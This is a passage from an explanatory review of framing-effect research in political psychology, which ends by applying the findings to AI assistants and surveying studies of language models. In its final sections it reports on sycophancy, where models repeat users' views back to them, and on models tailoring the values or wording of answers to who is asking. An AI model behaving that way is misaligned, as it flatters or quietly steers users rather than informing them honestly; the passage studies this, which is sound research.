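Frames do not always change importance, even on a familiar subject. For a 2006 conference paper, Levine and Stephenson gave students in Canada and the United States statements about cutting government programmes to reduce debt. The frame significantly affected opinion in the American sample. In the Canadian sample, the frames alone did not significantly affect opinion or the importance of beliefs about welfare, although the source of the statement did matter. The Canadian result is consistent with the idea that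 frames change opinion by changing importance, since opinions should stay the same if neither weights nor beliefs change. But it is weak support, because a frame that had no effect at all would produce the same result.

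## Evidence that frames also change what people believe

The Klan experiments measured how important students found different considerations, but not what they believed about the rally. Slothuus measured both importance and beliefs in his experiment on Danish welfare policy, and found that the article a student read affected both. He concluded that a frame can change opinions by changing either one, depending on who reads it.

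### One welfare bill in two articles

The Danish government had proposed a bill to cap welfare payments and cut them automatically after six months. It presented the bill as an incentive to find work. Opposition parties and interest groups replied that many recipients could not find jobs, so the bill would only make more people poor. In 2004 Slothuus turned these positions into two newspaper articles and tested them on students at seven folk high schools, which Danes usually attend between high school and college.

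The job article had the headline "More people to be forced into jobs" and quoted the employment minister. The poverty article had the headline "New bill creates more poverty" and quoted the leader of an association of social service managers. Both articles reported that a family could lose up to 2,580 kroner a month and mentioned the opposing argument. A control group read about an unrelated subject, the movement of terrorist money.

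Researchers can use a control group to tell which article moved opinion, which they could not do with the two Klan newscasts. Slothuus had also asked most of the students for their opinion five to 14 days earlier. The table gives average support for cutting benefits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns cover the 258 students who took part in both sessions, and the last covers all 328 who took part in the second.

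| Article | Before reading | After reading | After reading, all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Poverty | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The gap of 0.19 between the two welfare articles is a little more than one point on the seven-point scale the students used. The average reader of the job article slightly favoured the cuts, while the average reader of the poverty article opposed them.

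The evidence for the poverty article alone is weaker. Slothuus used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so require less evidence for significance. On the more common two-sided test, the poverty article's effect would fall just short of significance, whether one compares its readers with the control group or with their own earlier answers. The difference between the two welfare articles is significant on either test.

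### The effect on weights and on beliefs

Readers of the job article rated the incentive to work as more important than readers of the poverty article (0.78 against 0.70, again on a scale from 0 to 1). They also cared more about the cost of benefits (0.41 against 0.35) and less about the idea that nobody should be poor (0.86 against 0.91). These differences look like changes in importance, but readers of the job article were also more inclined to blame recipients for being on welfare (0.46 against 0.39), which is a difference in belief. The two groups hardly differed in how much they blamed outside causes, such as bad luck or a weak economy.

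When Slothuus controlled for all these measures, the effect of the frame on support fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The importance of incentives, the importance of cost, and blame each accounted for a significant part of the effect. The idea that nobody should be poor did not, because students who rated it higher were no less likely to support the bill once the other measures were in the model.

The variables he measured therefore accounted for less than half of the framing effect, whereas in the Klan data a single importance rating accounted for nearly all of it. The rest of his effect could have come from a change in the importance of some consideration missing from his list, or from a change in a belief he did not ask about. One candidate is the belief about how many people the bill would make poor, since the poverty article made a direct claim about that and the questionnaire did not cover it.

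The change in beliefs about recipients is unsurprising, because the articles contained competing claims about why people are on welfare, which is what the belief questions were about. In the job article, the minister said that some people categorically refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the social services leader said that most recipients are highly motivated but that employers do not want their qualifications. Slothuus gave both groups the same facts about the bill but different claims about the people it would affect. His result is therefore good evidence that a realistic news frame can change beliefs, but much weaker evidence that emphasis can do so when the information stays the same.

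The measures of belief and importance also overlap. Slothuus measured students' beliefs by asking how important each explanation was "as a reason for people receiving welfare benefits". A student who thinks laziness is common should give it a high score, but so might one who thinks it is rare and has come to feel strongly about it. One of the four belief items that blamed recipients was that generous benefits leave people no incentive to work, which is close to the importance item about always having an incentive. The analysis may therefore attribute some changes in importance to belief, or the reverse.

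### Who responded, and by which process

Slothuus expected the process to depend on political awareness, which he measured with six factual questions, such as whether Austria belonged to the European Union. He also expected people with strong values to resist both kinds of change. Someone with a firm view about economic equality already knows which considerations matter most to her and which new claims to reject. He counted students as having strong values if they scored near either end of a scale measuring support for equality, and weak values if they scored in between.

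| Group | Students | Effect of the frame | Process that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least aware | 49 | 0.11 (not significant) | Neither |
| Moderately aware | 69 | 0.31 | Importance and belief |
| Most aware | 88 | 0.16 | Importance |
| Weak values | 92 | 0.20 | Importance and belief |
| Strong values | 67 | 0.10 (not significant) | Neither |

The pattern fits his predictions closely, but the groups are too small to establish it. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the difference between the groups being significant. The effect in the whole sample had a standard error of about 0.044. If opinions varied as much within each subgroup as they did overall, the standard error would be about 0.09 for the least aware students and 0.07 for the most aware. The effects in these two groups differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.12. The effects for students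 with weak and strong values differ by 0.10, which is about one standard error.

So the experiment doesn't show that people who know little about politics, or who have strong values, are immune to framing. A researcher would need roughly 650 people in each of two such groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between them. The split between the two processes is even less certain, because it depends on which of several small paths happened to reach significance in groups of 69 and 88.

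A much larger experiment supports the general finding but not the difference by knowledge. Lecheler and de Vreese (2012), in *News framing and public opinion*, tested belief content and importance as mediators with 1,537 participants. Both accounted for part of the framing effect, belief content more than importance. But knowledgeable participants were more affected through both routes, whereas Slothuus had found no belief change among his best-informed students.

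The topic may explain the difference. Lecheler and de Vreese (2019) point out in their textbook, *News Framing Effects*, that the 2012 experiment concerned European Union politics, which even people who generally follow politics knew little about. A well-informed Dane who had heard every argument about welfare could still learn something from an article about the EU. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing a result they had not expected.

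Further evidence comes from Lecheler's dissertation, *Framing politics* (2010). Participants who considered an issue personally important responded more through importance change, and those who did not responded more through content change, as one would expect if people learn about the subjects they care about and afterwards have more to reweigh and less to learn. But the dissertation also complicates the Danish result. Lecheler chose trade as an issue of low public importance, yet a frame about trade had large effects, while a frame about welfare had none. Whether a welfare frame changes opinion at all evidently depends on something other than the subject, perhaps the particular claims in the article or how recently people have heard them.

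### Why the mediation evidence is weak on both sides

The doubts about the Klan mediation analysis apply equally to studies that find a change in belief. Slothuus, too, randomised only the article and measured the mediators afterwards, so a general dislike of welfare recipients could make blame look like a cause of students' opinions.

Students may also have chosen answers that justified their opinions, and a little algebra shows how far that could distort the result. Suppose the article changes a student's opinion by some unknown route, and she then adjusts her other answers to agree with it:

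O = aT + e

M = gO + u

Here T is the article she read, O is her opinion, and M is her rating of importance or her belief. The terms e and u stand for everything else that affects her answers. In this example M has no influence on O, so there is no mediation at all. But if a researcher controls for M, the estimated effect of the article still falls, from a to:

a(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between M and O among people who read the same article. To get from 0.19 to 0.11, r has to be about 0.65. That is not an unusual figure. The correlation between tolerance and the importance of public order in the Klan data was about as strong. So the drop that Slothuus found could have come from mediation, from students justifying their opinions, or from some of each.

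Slothuus averaged four answers to measure beliefs about blame but used a single answer for each importance rating, so his analysis would tend to overstate how much of the effect came through belief rather than importance.

Some researchers have asked people to write down their thoughts instead of using rating scales. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people listed more thoughts that matched the frame they had read, which the researchers treated as a sign of importance. But a person who lists three thoughts about public order after reading a story about fights may consider public order more important, may have learned something about it, or may just have it in mind.

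A frame can also work through feelings. In a study by Kühne and colleagues that McLeod and colleagues describe, an article that held specific individuals responsible for a traffic accident made readers angrier. Their anger made information about punishment come to mind more easily and led them to favour harsher penalties. Neither the Klan experiments nor the Danish one measured anger. If an article about people who refuse to work makes a reader angry, she may blame recipients more and care more about incentives. A model that treats importance and belief as separate parallel routes would then leave out this common cause.

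Lecheler and de Vreese acknowledge a growing literature, including work by Bullock, Green and Ha, that considers mediation analyses based on simple survey experiments flawed. They call for better theories of which process comes first and for experiments designed to test mediation. The evidence that frames change beliefs is currently stronger than the evidence that those changed beliefs then change opinions. Random assignment lets us attribute the difference in blame between the two Danish groups to the frames, but it doesn't show that blame changed support for the bill.

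### A design that would do better

A better experiment would vary information and emphasis separately. McLeod and colleagues recommend factorial designs, in which researchers randomise two or more features of a message independently. They can then estimate the effect of each feature and see whether that effect depends on the other features.

For the rally, this would take four versions of a news report, two opening with free speech and two with public order. All four would contain the same sentences in different orders, except that one version in each pair would also include a sentence saying that about one in ten rallies of this kind had led to fights.

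Suppose that opening with public order lowers support for the permit by 0.4 points when the report omits the figure, but by only 0.1 when the report includes it. Then most of the effect arose because readers without the figure took the order of the report as a sign that violence was likely. If the effect stayed at 0.4 with the figure included, a change in that belief could not explain it, and importance change would become a more likely explanation.

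The researchers would have to ask readers how likely they thought a fight was, because if estimates still differed between the two orders, the figure would not have held that belief constant. They would also need to measure other beliefs, such as how badly people might get hurt. The figure might also reduce the effect of emphasis just by distracting readers, so a further version should include an equally striking number unrelated to violence.

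Several weeks before people read the report, the researchers would ask everyone for their opinion, their considerations, the weight they give each one and their estimate of the danger. They could then see how each person's weights changed, whereas Slothuus could only compare groups. After reading the report, some people would answer the questions about importance and belief before giving their opinion, some afterwards, and some would give only their opinion. If importance ratings tracked opinions closely only when people gave their opinion first, that would suggest that people were using the ratings to justify their opinions.

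Even with this design, researchers could test for content change fairly directly but would mostly have to infer importance change from whatever effect remains once beliefs are fixed. They can set a belief, at least roughly, by giving everyone the same credible figure. Setting the weight people give a consideration is much harder. If researchers ask people to write about why public order matters, for example, some may think of a danger they had never considered, which is content change.

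### Whether emphasis or information does the work

Some critics think little of the measured framing effect would remain if the effects of persuasion and new information were removed. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, cite several, including Scheufele and Iyengar, who caution that common designs cannot separate framing from these and other influences. Leeper and Slothuus state the challenge most directly in the subtitle of a 2015 working paper, *How Information, Not Emphasis, Changes Opinions*.

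Critics object that the two messages in a typical framing experiment differ in more than emphasis. One contains claims that the other lacks, and a reasonable person might change her mind on learning them. The Danish articles differ in this way too, despite careful balancing. McLeod and colleagues agree that it is hard to tell framing from persuasion when emphasis frames differ substantially in the information they contain. If the critics are right, researchers have attributed to emphasis effects that came from the added information, a problem that also arises in studies of AI persuasion.

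The obvious remedy is to give both groups the same facts and change only the headline or the order, but readers can also draw information from the order itself. If the van driver's answer about the congestion charge begins with the daily cost, she may suppose that the assistant put the largest effect first and conclude that the charge is larger than she had expected. Flusberg and colleagues similarly treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

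This dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether the versions of the message contained different facts or the same facts with different emphasis. The second is whether the reader changed her beliefs or the weights she gave to considerations. New facts usually work by changing beliefs, but emphasis can change either beliefs or weights. An experiment that held every fact constant and still found an effect on opinion would answer the critics on the first question, but would leave open whether the effect came from a change in weights.

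Scheufele and Iyengar went further in later work with a co-author, proposing that researchers keep the word "framing" for equivalency frames, which present the same information in different ways. Lecheler and de Vreese reject this as too narrow, because journalists seldom restate the same numbers as gains or losses and nearly always choose which aspects of an issue to cover. But they concede that frames with very different arguments, such as the free speech and public order stories about the Klan, may stretch the psychological idea of framing, which makes the best-known experiment in the field one of the harder cases to defend against the critics.

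### What spillover to other issues can show

Hopkins and Mummolo looked at whether a message changed people's opinions on issues it did not mention. If an argument about terrorism works by rallying people to a party, it should move their opinions on many partisan issues. Its effect should be mostly limited to terrorism and closely related issues if it instead works by making people give more weight to considerations about terrorism.

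In a December 2011 survey of 3,318 American adults, three-quarters read arguments from an unnamed senator and the rest read none. On both terrorism and crime, the senator called for action before anyone got hurt. On both economic stimulus and health care, the senator asked how people could trust a government that cannot balance its own budget. All participants gave their views on federal spending in these four areas and on aid to the poor.

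The table shows how far each argument moved opinion towards the senator's side on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who read nothing. His side meant more spending on terrorism and crime, and less on everything else. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4.

| Argument | Terrorism | Crime | Stimulus | Health care | Aid to the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
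| Crime | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Stimulus | −0.2 | −0.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Health care | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The arguments about terrorism and stimulus had clear effects on their own issues and little effect elsewhere. The crime argument moved opinion on terrorism more than opinion on crime, and the health care argument moved opinion on stimulus slightly more than opinion on health care. Hopkins and Mummolo conclude that framing effects are narrow, with limited spillover to issues that people discuss in similar terms. This is convincing for the terrorism and stimulus arguments, but the effects of the crime and health care arguments on different issues are too similar and too uncertain to tell apart.

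The results make it unlikely that the arguments worked mainly by reminding people which party they supported, since health care and stimulus spending were both highly partisan issues and the stimulus argument hardly moved opinion on health care. They are less helpful in deciding whether the arguments worked through emphasis or information. Hopkins and Mummolo wrote the arguments to be familiar, so that they would mostly change how people used what they already knew. But the stimulus argument, which had the largest effect, included the package's cost per person and a claim that the money had gone to wasteful projects. Someone who first learned this from the senator would have a new reason to oppose stimulus spending but not anything else, so a change in belief could produce the same narrow effect as a change in weight.

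The comparison with people who read nothing adds to the difficulty because it measures the effect of a whole argument. To isolate the effect of emphasis, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same claims and vary which ones stood out.

Spillover can still rule out some changes in belief. In the weighted-sum model, a person has a separate set of weights for each issue, but the same belief may bear on several issues. If the stimulus argument had convinced people that Washington wastes whatever it spends, they should also have become less willing to fund health care. Their support for health spending fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Opinions on health care may just have been harder to change, since even the health care argument had only a small effect, though two-thirds of those who read it found it convincing. But the result counts against a large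 change in beliefs about government in general, while a change in beliefs about the stimulus remains one possible explanation.

### What a narrower definition gains and costs

Researchers can accept all this evidence of belief change and still deny that it concerns framing if they use the term "framing effect" only for changes in the importance people give to considerations. In a passage Slothuus quotes, Nelson and Willey reserve "framing" for messages that restructure or reinterpret information people already have.

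The narrower definition has three advantages. It gives framing research its own subject, whereas the broader definition covers almost any message that selects some facts and changes someone's mind. It makes definite predictions about beliefs and about who should respond. It also picks out the most puzzling case, in which someone reaches a different conclusion without learning anything new.

Its main drawback is that researchers must establish the process behind an effect before they can call it framing, and the evidence about process is the weakest part of the field. In the Danish experiment, the 0.08 that passed through the measured mediators would be partly framing and partly persuasion, in proportions that depend on which measures one trusts, and the remaining 0.11 could not be classified as either.

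Another problem with the definition is that it would classify the same article differently for different readers. If we take the subgroup results at face value, the poverty and job articles would have only framed the most aware students, but both framed and persuaded the moderately aware, who responded most strongly. An editor would have to survey her subscribers to find out whether she had published a frame.

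Slothuus raises the further problem that an ordinary argument may also change the weight someone gives to a consideration she already holds. A campaigner might persuade the resident that public order deserves more weight in this decision without telling her anything new. The narrower definition would count that as a framing effect too, and the distinction between framing and persuasion would no longer match any difference between kinds of message.

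Lecheler and de Vreese suggest a compromise that keeps most of what Nelson and Willey want. They distinguish the traditional "framing effect", which works by changing the importance people give to considerations, from the "effect of a frame", which can work through any process. Researchers can then report which of a frame's effects involved a change in belief. Under this scheme, the job article is an emphasis frame for every student who read it, and its effect on how much they blamed recipients counts as an effect of the frame, whether or not it also changed the weight they gave to work incentives.

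## When emphasis changes opinions, and by how much

The two experiments that did most to establish how frames work found effects of quite different sizes. The Klan newscasts moved tolerance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers of the two Danish welfare articles differed by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, calculated from the standard error of the difference. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behaviour. Effects were small when people met competing frames.

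By convention, half a standard deviation is a medium effect and a fifth is a small one. Suppose a city is evenly split over the rally permit, opinions follow a bell curve, and a news story moves everyone equally towards granting it. A medium effect would raise support from 50% to 69%, and a small one to 58%. If only 10% had supported the permit at the start, the same effects would raise support to 22% and 14%. So the number of people who change sides depends heavily on how many were near the dividing line.

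The pool contains equivalency frames as well as emphasis frames, so its average may differ from the average for emphasis frames alone, though probably only modestly. If equivalency frames made up a tenth of the pool, as in the count that Sahn and colleagues cite, and had twice the effect of emphasis frames, an overall average of 0.50 would imply about 0.45 for emphasis frames.

The results for behaviour and attitudes are easy to reconcile. The resident may go from slightly opposing the permit to slightly supporting it and still not write to the council, because writing takes an evening and her new opinion is mild. A frame that changes what people tell a researcher may therefore have little effect on what they do, unless acting takes almost no effort.

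### Whether readers trust the source

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman tested whether a frame works regardless of who presents it. Some participants read an article about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The article stressed either free speech or public safety, and appeared to come from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Other participants read a statement about government aid to the poor, which stressed either humanitarian concerns or public spending. Druckman attributed the statement to either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show.

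The frames changed opinions when they came from the newspaper or the general, but not when they came from the tabloid or the talk show host. The credible sources also changed how important participants thought the emphasized considerations were. Druckman concluded that people have to find a source credible before it can frame an issue for them. He suggested that framing effects may occur because people look to trusted sources for guidance, not because elites manipulate them.

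This counts against the idea that frames work automatically. A story about fights brings fights to mind whether it runs in a tabloid or a broadsheet, so if people judged the rally by whatever they had read about last, both versions should have changed their opinions. The result fits importance change better. Readers seem to have treated the emphasis as advice about what matters, and to have ignored it when they had a low opinion of the source.

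The stronger effect of frames from credible sources also fits content change, in which a frame alters what people believe. When a respected newspaper leads with the risk of violence, a reader may infer that its editors have good grounds to expect some. Birnbaum's averaging studies would predict the same thing. Credibility may therefore make a frame more effective by changing either people's beliefs or the weight they give them. The experiments also compared sources from opposite ends of the credibility scale, so it is hard to say how much a moderate gain in trust would matter.

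### When readers meet more than one frame

Politicians rarely get to frame an issue unopposed, but nearly all the experiments before Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) showed people a frame on one side of an issue or no frame at all. The paper argued that these earlier methods exaggerated the importance of framing in the real world, according to adambrown.info's notes on the paper, *Chong and Druckman Framing public opinion in competitive democracies*.

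Chong and Druckman varied which frames people saw, how many, and how often. One experiment concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. A separate group of people first judged which arguments were strong and which were weak. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the limits, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against them. The weak arguments were that compact development builds a sense of community, and that voters do not understand land use well enough to decide. A second experiment used an extremist group's request to hold a rally.

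Chong and Druckman found that strong frames moved opinion and weak ones mostly did not, even when repeated. When people saw two strong frames on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and their opinions ended up close to those of people who had seen neither. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong one. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people encounter it, and that competition changes the influence of framing without removing it.

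The weighted-sum model shows why competition could have this effect. Suppose the resident starts with her original values and weights, and a strong story doubles the weight of the consideration it stresses relative to the other.

| What the resident reads | Weight on free speech | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Free speech story | 0.52 | +0.59 |
| Public order story | 0.21 | −0.94 |
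| Both stories | 0.35 | −0.25 |

If she reads both stories, each doubles one weight, so the ratio between the weights stays the same. If the public order story were weak and raised the relative weight of its consideration by only a tenth, reading both would leave her at +0.47, close to where the free speech story alone would have put her.

If two strong frames produce no average change in opinion, they may have left everyone's opinion alone, or they may have pushed some people up and others down by equal amounts. The pretest also doesn't explain why an argument is strong. It shows that people find some arguments more convincing than others, and the main experiment then confirms that those arguments persuade a different group of people. Using different people makes the result less circular, but a writer still can't predict the strength of a new argument without testing it.

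### Talking to people who read something else

A reader can also meet a competing frame in conversation. For *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson gave people an article about campaign finance reform in the United States, which would limit political donations and spending. One version stressed that the limits restrict free speech, and the other stressed the influence of special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without any discussion. Others first discussed the issue in a small group, where either everyone had read the same version or the group included readers of both.

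The articles changed the opinions of people who did not discuss them. The effect persisted when people discussed the articles with others who had read the same version, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of different versions. Evidently, discussion removed the effect only when somebody brought up the considerations that the others' article had played down.

The mixed groups differed from the other groups in more than emphasis. Someone who hears a stranger defend the opposite view learns new arguments and learns that sensible people hold them, and either could moderate her opinion. So the experiment shows that discussion in mixed groups undoes a framing effect, but not whether it does so by restoring the weight people had given to each consideration or by giving them new beliefs. The experiment also brought the two sides together deliberately, whereas people outside a laboratory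 often discuss politics with friends who get their news from the same places. Those conversations are closer to the group discussions that made no difference.

### How settled the reader's view is

A frame should have less effect on someone who has already thought an issue through. *Issue Importance as a Moderator of Framing Effects* (Lecheler, de Vreese and Slothuus, 2009) tested this and found that a frame had a large effect for trade but none for welfare, the more important issue. The contrast between the two issues in Lecheler's dissertation comes from this study. One explanation is that people hold stronger and better-supported opinions on issues they care about, so a single article does little to change them.

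Two issues always differ in more than importance, though. Trade is more remote from most people's lives than welfare, and it divides the parties along different lines. Shehata, Glogger and colleagues (2024), in *Same News Frames, Different Issues*, tried to reduce this problem by choosing two issues that are similar in most respects but not equally familiar. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are both global, human-caused problems on which scientists largely agree, but Swedish newspapers have covered climate change far more.

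The researchers recruited 1,956 Swedes from a panel based on random sampling and asked about their beliefs in December 2020. Seven weeks later, most participants read a news story about either antibiotic resistance or climate change that stressed either its economic costs or its effects on public health. Control groups read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone to say in their own words what the largest problem would be and to rate the future impact on the economy from 1 to 7. Antibiotic resistance was the less familiar issue. Before reading anything, 26% had said they did not know how it affects society, compared with 14% for climate change.

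The frame had a weaker effect for climate change, the more familiar issue, in the open answers but not on the rating scale. In the open answers, reading an economic story multiplied the odds of mentioning the economy or costs by about ten for antibiotic resistance and by a little over two for climate change. On the rating scale, the economic stories had almost the same effect for both issues, 0.26 points for antibiotic resistance and 0.29 for climate change. Perhaps people who know little about a subject name whatever they have just read about, but their estimates of its impact move no more than anyone else's.

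Certainty moderated the effect more consistently. Participants had rated how certain they were of their beliefs from 1 to 7 before reading any stories. An economic story raised the rated economic impact by about 0.47 points among the least certain and about 0.17 among the most certain, and the open answers showed the same tendency. Anderson's averaging model allows for this. If a person's initial impression has weight p, new information moves her 1 − p times as far as it would if she had no prior view. But certainty was not randomised, so something correlated with it, such as an interest in science, could be responsible.

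Certainty is different from strong values or political awareness. A person can be sure that climate change will be expensive without knowing much about politics. The Danish study examined strong values and political awareness, but in groups too small to support firm conclusions.

### How long the effect lasts

When Druckman and Nelson contacted their participants again ten days later, the effect of the campaign finance articles had disappeared. In the Swedish experiment, Shehata and colleagues also waited ten days, then had some participants read a second story that either repeated the first frame or presented a competing one. Others read nothing more, which showed how much the effect faded without further exposure. The figures below give the rated economic impact, on the seven-point scale, relative to people who had read no stories.

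| When participants gave the rating | Difference from control group |
|---|---|
| Straight after an economic story | +0.38 |
| Ten days after an economic story, whatever they read next | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Straight after a second economic story | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Straight after an economic story, with a health story ten days earlier | +0.30 |

Even the immediate effect was small in absolute terms, at about a third of a point. The estimated probability of mentioning economic problems in the open question rose from 2% to 7%. The effect was no longer statistically detectable ten days later. The second row includes people who had by then read another economic story, so the average for everyone else was probably nearer 0.12.

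The last two rows show no sign that the effects of frames accumulate. People who read two economic stories did not move further than people who read a health story and then an economic one. The two estimates are close, and the fact that only one reached significance means little. In the open answers, both sequences had significant effects of almost the same size, so what people had read most recently mattered more than how often they had read it.

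Shehata and colleagues think that accessibility explains this pattern: each story briefly brings economic considerations to mind, but the effect fades so much that people process the next story as if they had never read the first. That is reasonable, but they didn't measure response times, and forgetting would produce much the same pattern. They also acknowledge that their stories contained different information. Someone who read a story comparing the cost of antibiotic resistance with the 2008 financial crisis could have raised her estimate because she learned something, then lowered it when she forgot the comparison. The Klan experiment, which did measure response times, found no difference in accessibility between the frames.

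Neither experiment measured the effect in the first few days after the start. An effect that halved every three days would keep more than three-quarters of its original size the next morning, but by day ten it would be down to a tenth, too small for either study to detect. Measurements at the start and on day ten cannot distinguish this from an effect that vanished overnight. The difference matters for someone who votes or signs something the next day.

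The Swedish study also measured a belief about the economy, rather than an attitude to a policy or the weight people gave a consideration. These might not fade together. A reader might forget a figure within a week but still think costs deserve more attention, or remember the figure and stop giving costs extra weight. Druckman and Nelson did measure opinions and found that the effect disappeared there too. That makes a general pattern more likely, but two studies with the same interval are limited evidence for one.

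Other research suggests that some effects last longer. Shehata and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lecheler and others in which repeating a frame had a longer-lasting effect than showing it once, and a 2012 study by Druckman and others in which repetition produced stronger attitudes that resisted a later counter-frame. They suggest that the difference may depend on how hard people think. Readers who put little effort into a news story respond to whichever story they saw last, while readers with a reason to work through it may form a lasting opinion that affects how they interpret the next story.

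### A private conversation with one trusted source

None of these experiments used an AI source, and most gave people an article they had not asked for. Applying their results to the van driver who asks an assistant about the congestion charge is therefore an inference.

The assistant's emphasis would affect her more if she trusted it. If she regards the assistant as knowledgeable and impartial, she has the same reason to follow its emphasis that Druckman's participants had with the *New York Times*. But she may respond as they did to the *Enquirer* if she thinks the assistant tells people what they want to hear.

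Privacy would probably also enlarge the effect. Nobody follows the assistant with a competing emphasis, and nobody else in the conversation has read the version written for the father of the child with asthma. If she mentions the charge to other drivers at the depot, they may have told their own assistants what they do for a living and received answers that also begin with the daily cost. In that case, their discussion would resemble one of Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, and the effect would persist.

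An assistant that knows her job can also choose a consideration she finds strong. Chong and Druckman had to test their frames on a general sample to establish how strong they were, but the daily cost of driving into the centre is obviously a strong consideration for someone who drives there for a living. Her job could also make the emphasis redundant. She has probably already thought about the cost, gives it a great deal of weight and is certain of her view, so an answer should change her opinion less. The effect should be larger when she asks about something she has never considered, such as how the city should spend the revenue.

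The form of the assistant's answers would make the effect smaller. The Klan and Danish stories were largely one-sided, whereas both of the assistant's answers contain every consideration and differ only in order. When the reply opens with the cost, she also reads the case for cleaner air, which partly counters the emphasis. She can also ask for the best argument on the other side, which a newspaper reader cannot do. This protects her only if she thinks to ask, and people who already trust an answer have little reason to.

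If she asks once, a month before the vote, the Swedish and American results suggest that little of the effect would remain by the time she votes. If she asks while queuing to vote, the effect would have no time to fade. If she consults the same assistant every few days and it opens with costs each time, each answer could renew the effect of the last, even if the effects never accumulate. Because she chose to ask, she may also think harder about the reply than she would about an article a researcher handed her, so her conclusion may last longer than ten days.

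## What language models change when they know who is asking

In the congestion charge example, the assistant's two answers differ only in the order of their facts. An assistant that has learned something about its users could also give the van driver and the father different reasons for the same stated conclusion, the same reasons for opposite conclusions, or different reasons and opposite conclusions. Researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, for this kind of adaptation, but they have mostly recorded which political side an answer took and only occasionally which considerations it stressed.

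### Different reasons for the same verdict

An early experiment in *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) comes closest to isolating emphasis because its prompts fixed the conclusion. Each prompt gave the model a situation, a verdict of moral or immoral, and a liberal or conservative political identity, then asked it to justify the verdict. When the model did so, its liberal and conservative responses could differ only in their reasons.

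Simmons sorted the reasons using Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgments to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Research in the United States suggests that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. Simmons used dictionaries of words associated with each concern to calculate its share of an answer's moral vocabulary:

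sᵢ = nᵢ / Σ n

Here nᵢ is the number of words associated with concern i, and Σ n is the total for all five concerns. Suppose the liberal justification of a verdict contains six moral words, three of them about care, and the conservative justification of the same verdict contains eight, two of them about care. Care's shares are 0.50 and 0.25, so changing the identity changed the emphasis on care by 0.25.

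Simmons ran 12,000 prompts about 3,000 situations on each of four models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families. Measuring five concerns in each model with three dictionaries gave 60 average differences. Forty-nine went in the direction the theory predicts, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. The 60 results are not independent, because the shares must add up to 1 and the dictionaries have many words in common. Still, the pattern is clear and shows that a model can justify the same verdict with different values.

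It is less clear that a model does this when it learns who is asking, because the identity in Simmons's prompts belonged to the speaker the model was simulating, not to a user. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes moral mimicry as adapting justifications to the prompter's perceived identity, which Simmons's experiment did not test. Word counts are also a crude measure of reasons, since "nobody was hurt" and "people were hurt" both count towards the care foundation.

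Simmons distinguishes sycophancy, the tendency of a model to repeat a user's views back to the user, from moral mimicry, which concerns the values an answer draws on rather than the view it expresses. Most later studies have examined sycophancy, but a few have tested whether the values a model stresses affect what it concludes or does. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) told models to prioritise one concern and then asked them to make a donation. Models told to prioritise preventing harm gave 39% less than models told to prioritise loyalty. Stressing a different value therefore changed the decision, though perhaps not in the direction most people would have guessed. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) examines the same question in politics by varying a model's moral values and observing its political position.

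### Contested words and loaded premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured which political side language models took. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, although some topics, such as gun control, applied to only one country. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters. The three closed models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna. Their dataset is called POLI-SHIFT.

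They used neutral questions from national election surveys as a baseline, then changed the question's terminology, its premise, or the information about the user. They scored every answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers closer to the side they had labeled "pro". In the terminology and premise tests, the models answered both by choosing an option and by writing free text. Three of the ten models, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, also judged the free text.

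To test terminology, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across all ten models and both formats, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points in the direction the words implied. Changing the words reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed models.

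These averages combine rates that differ widely by answer format, judge and model. Open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but in only 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the free-text rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna produced nearly all the multiple-choice reversals, reversing in 20.9% of pairs while neither of the others exceeded 0.9%. Some models also give contradictory answers when asked an identical question twice, so chance probably produced some of the reversals, but it could not easily have produced the consistent direction of the average shifts.

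Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the two wordings are not logically equivalent. "Illegal" implies something about the migrants that "undocumented" does not. A model that changes its answer may be responding to that implication or treating the word as a clue to what the user wants to hear.

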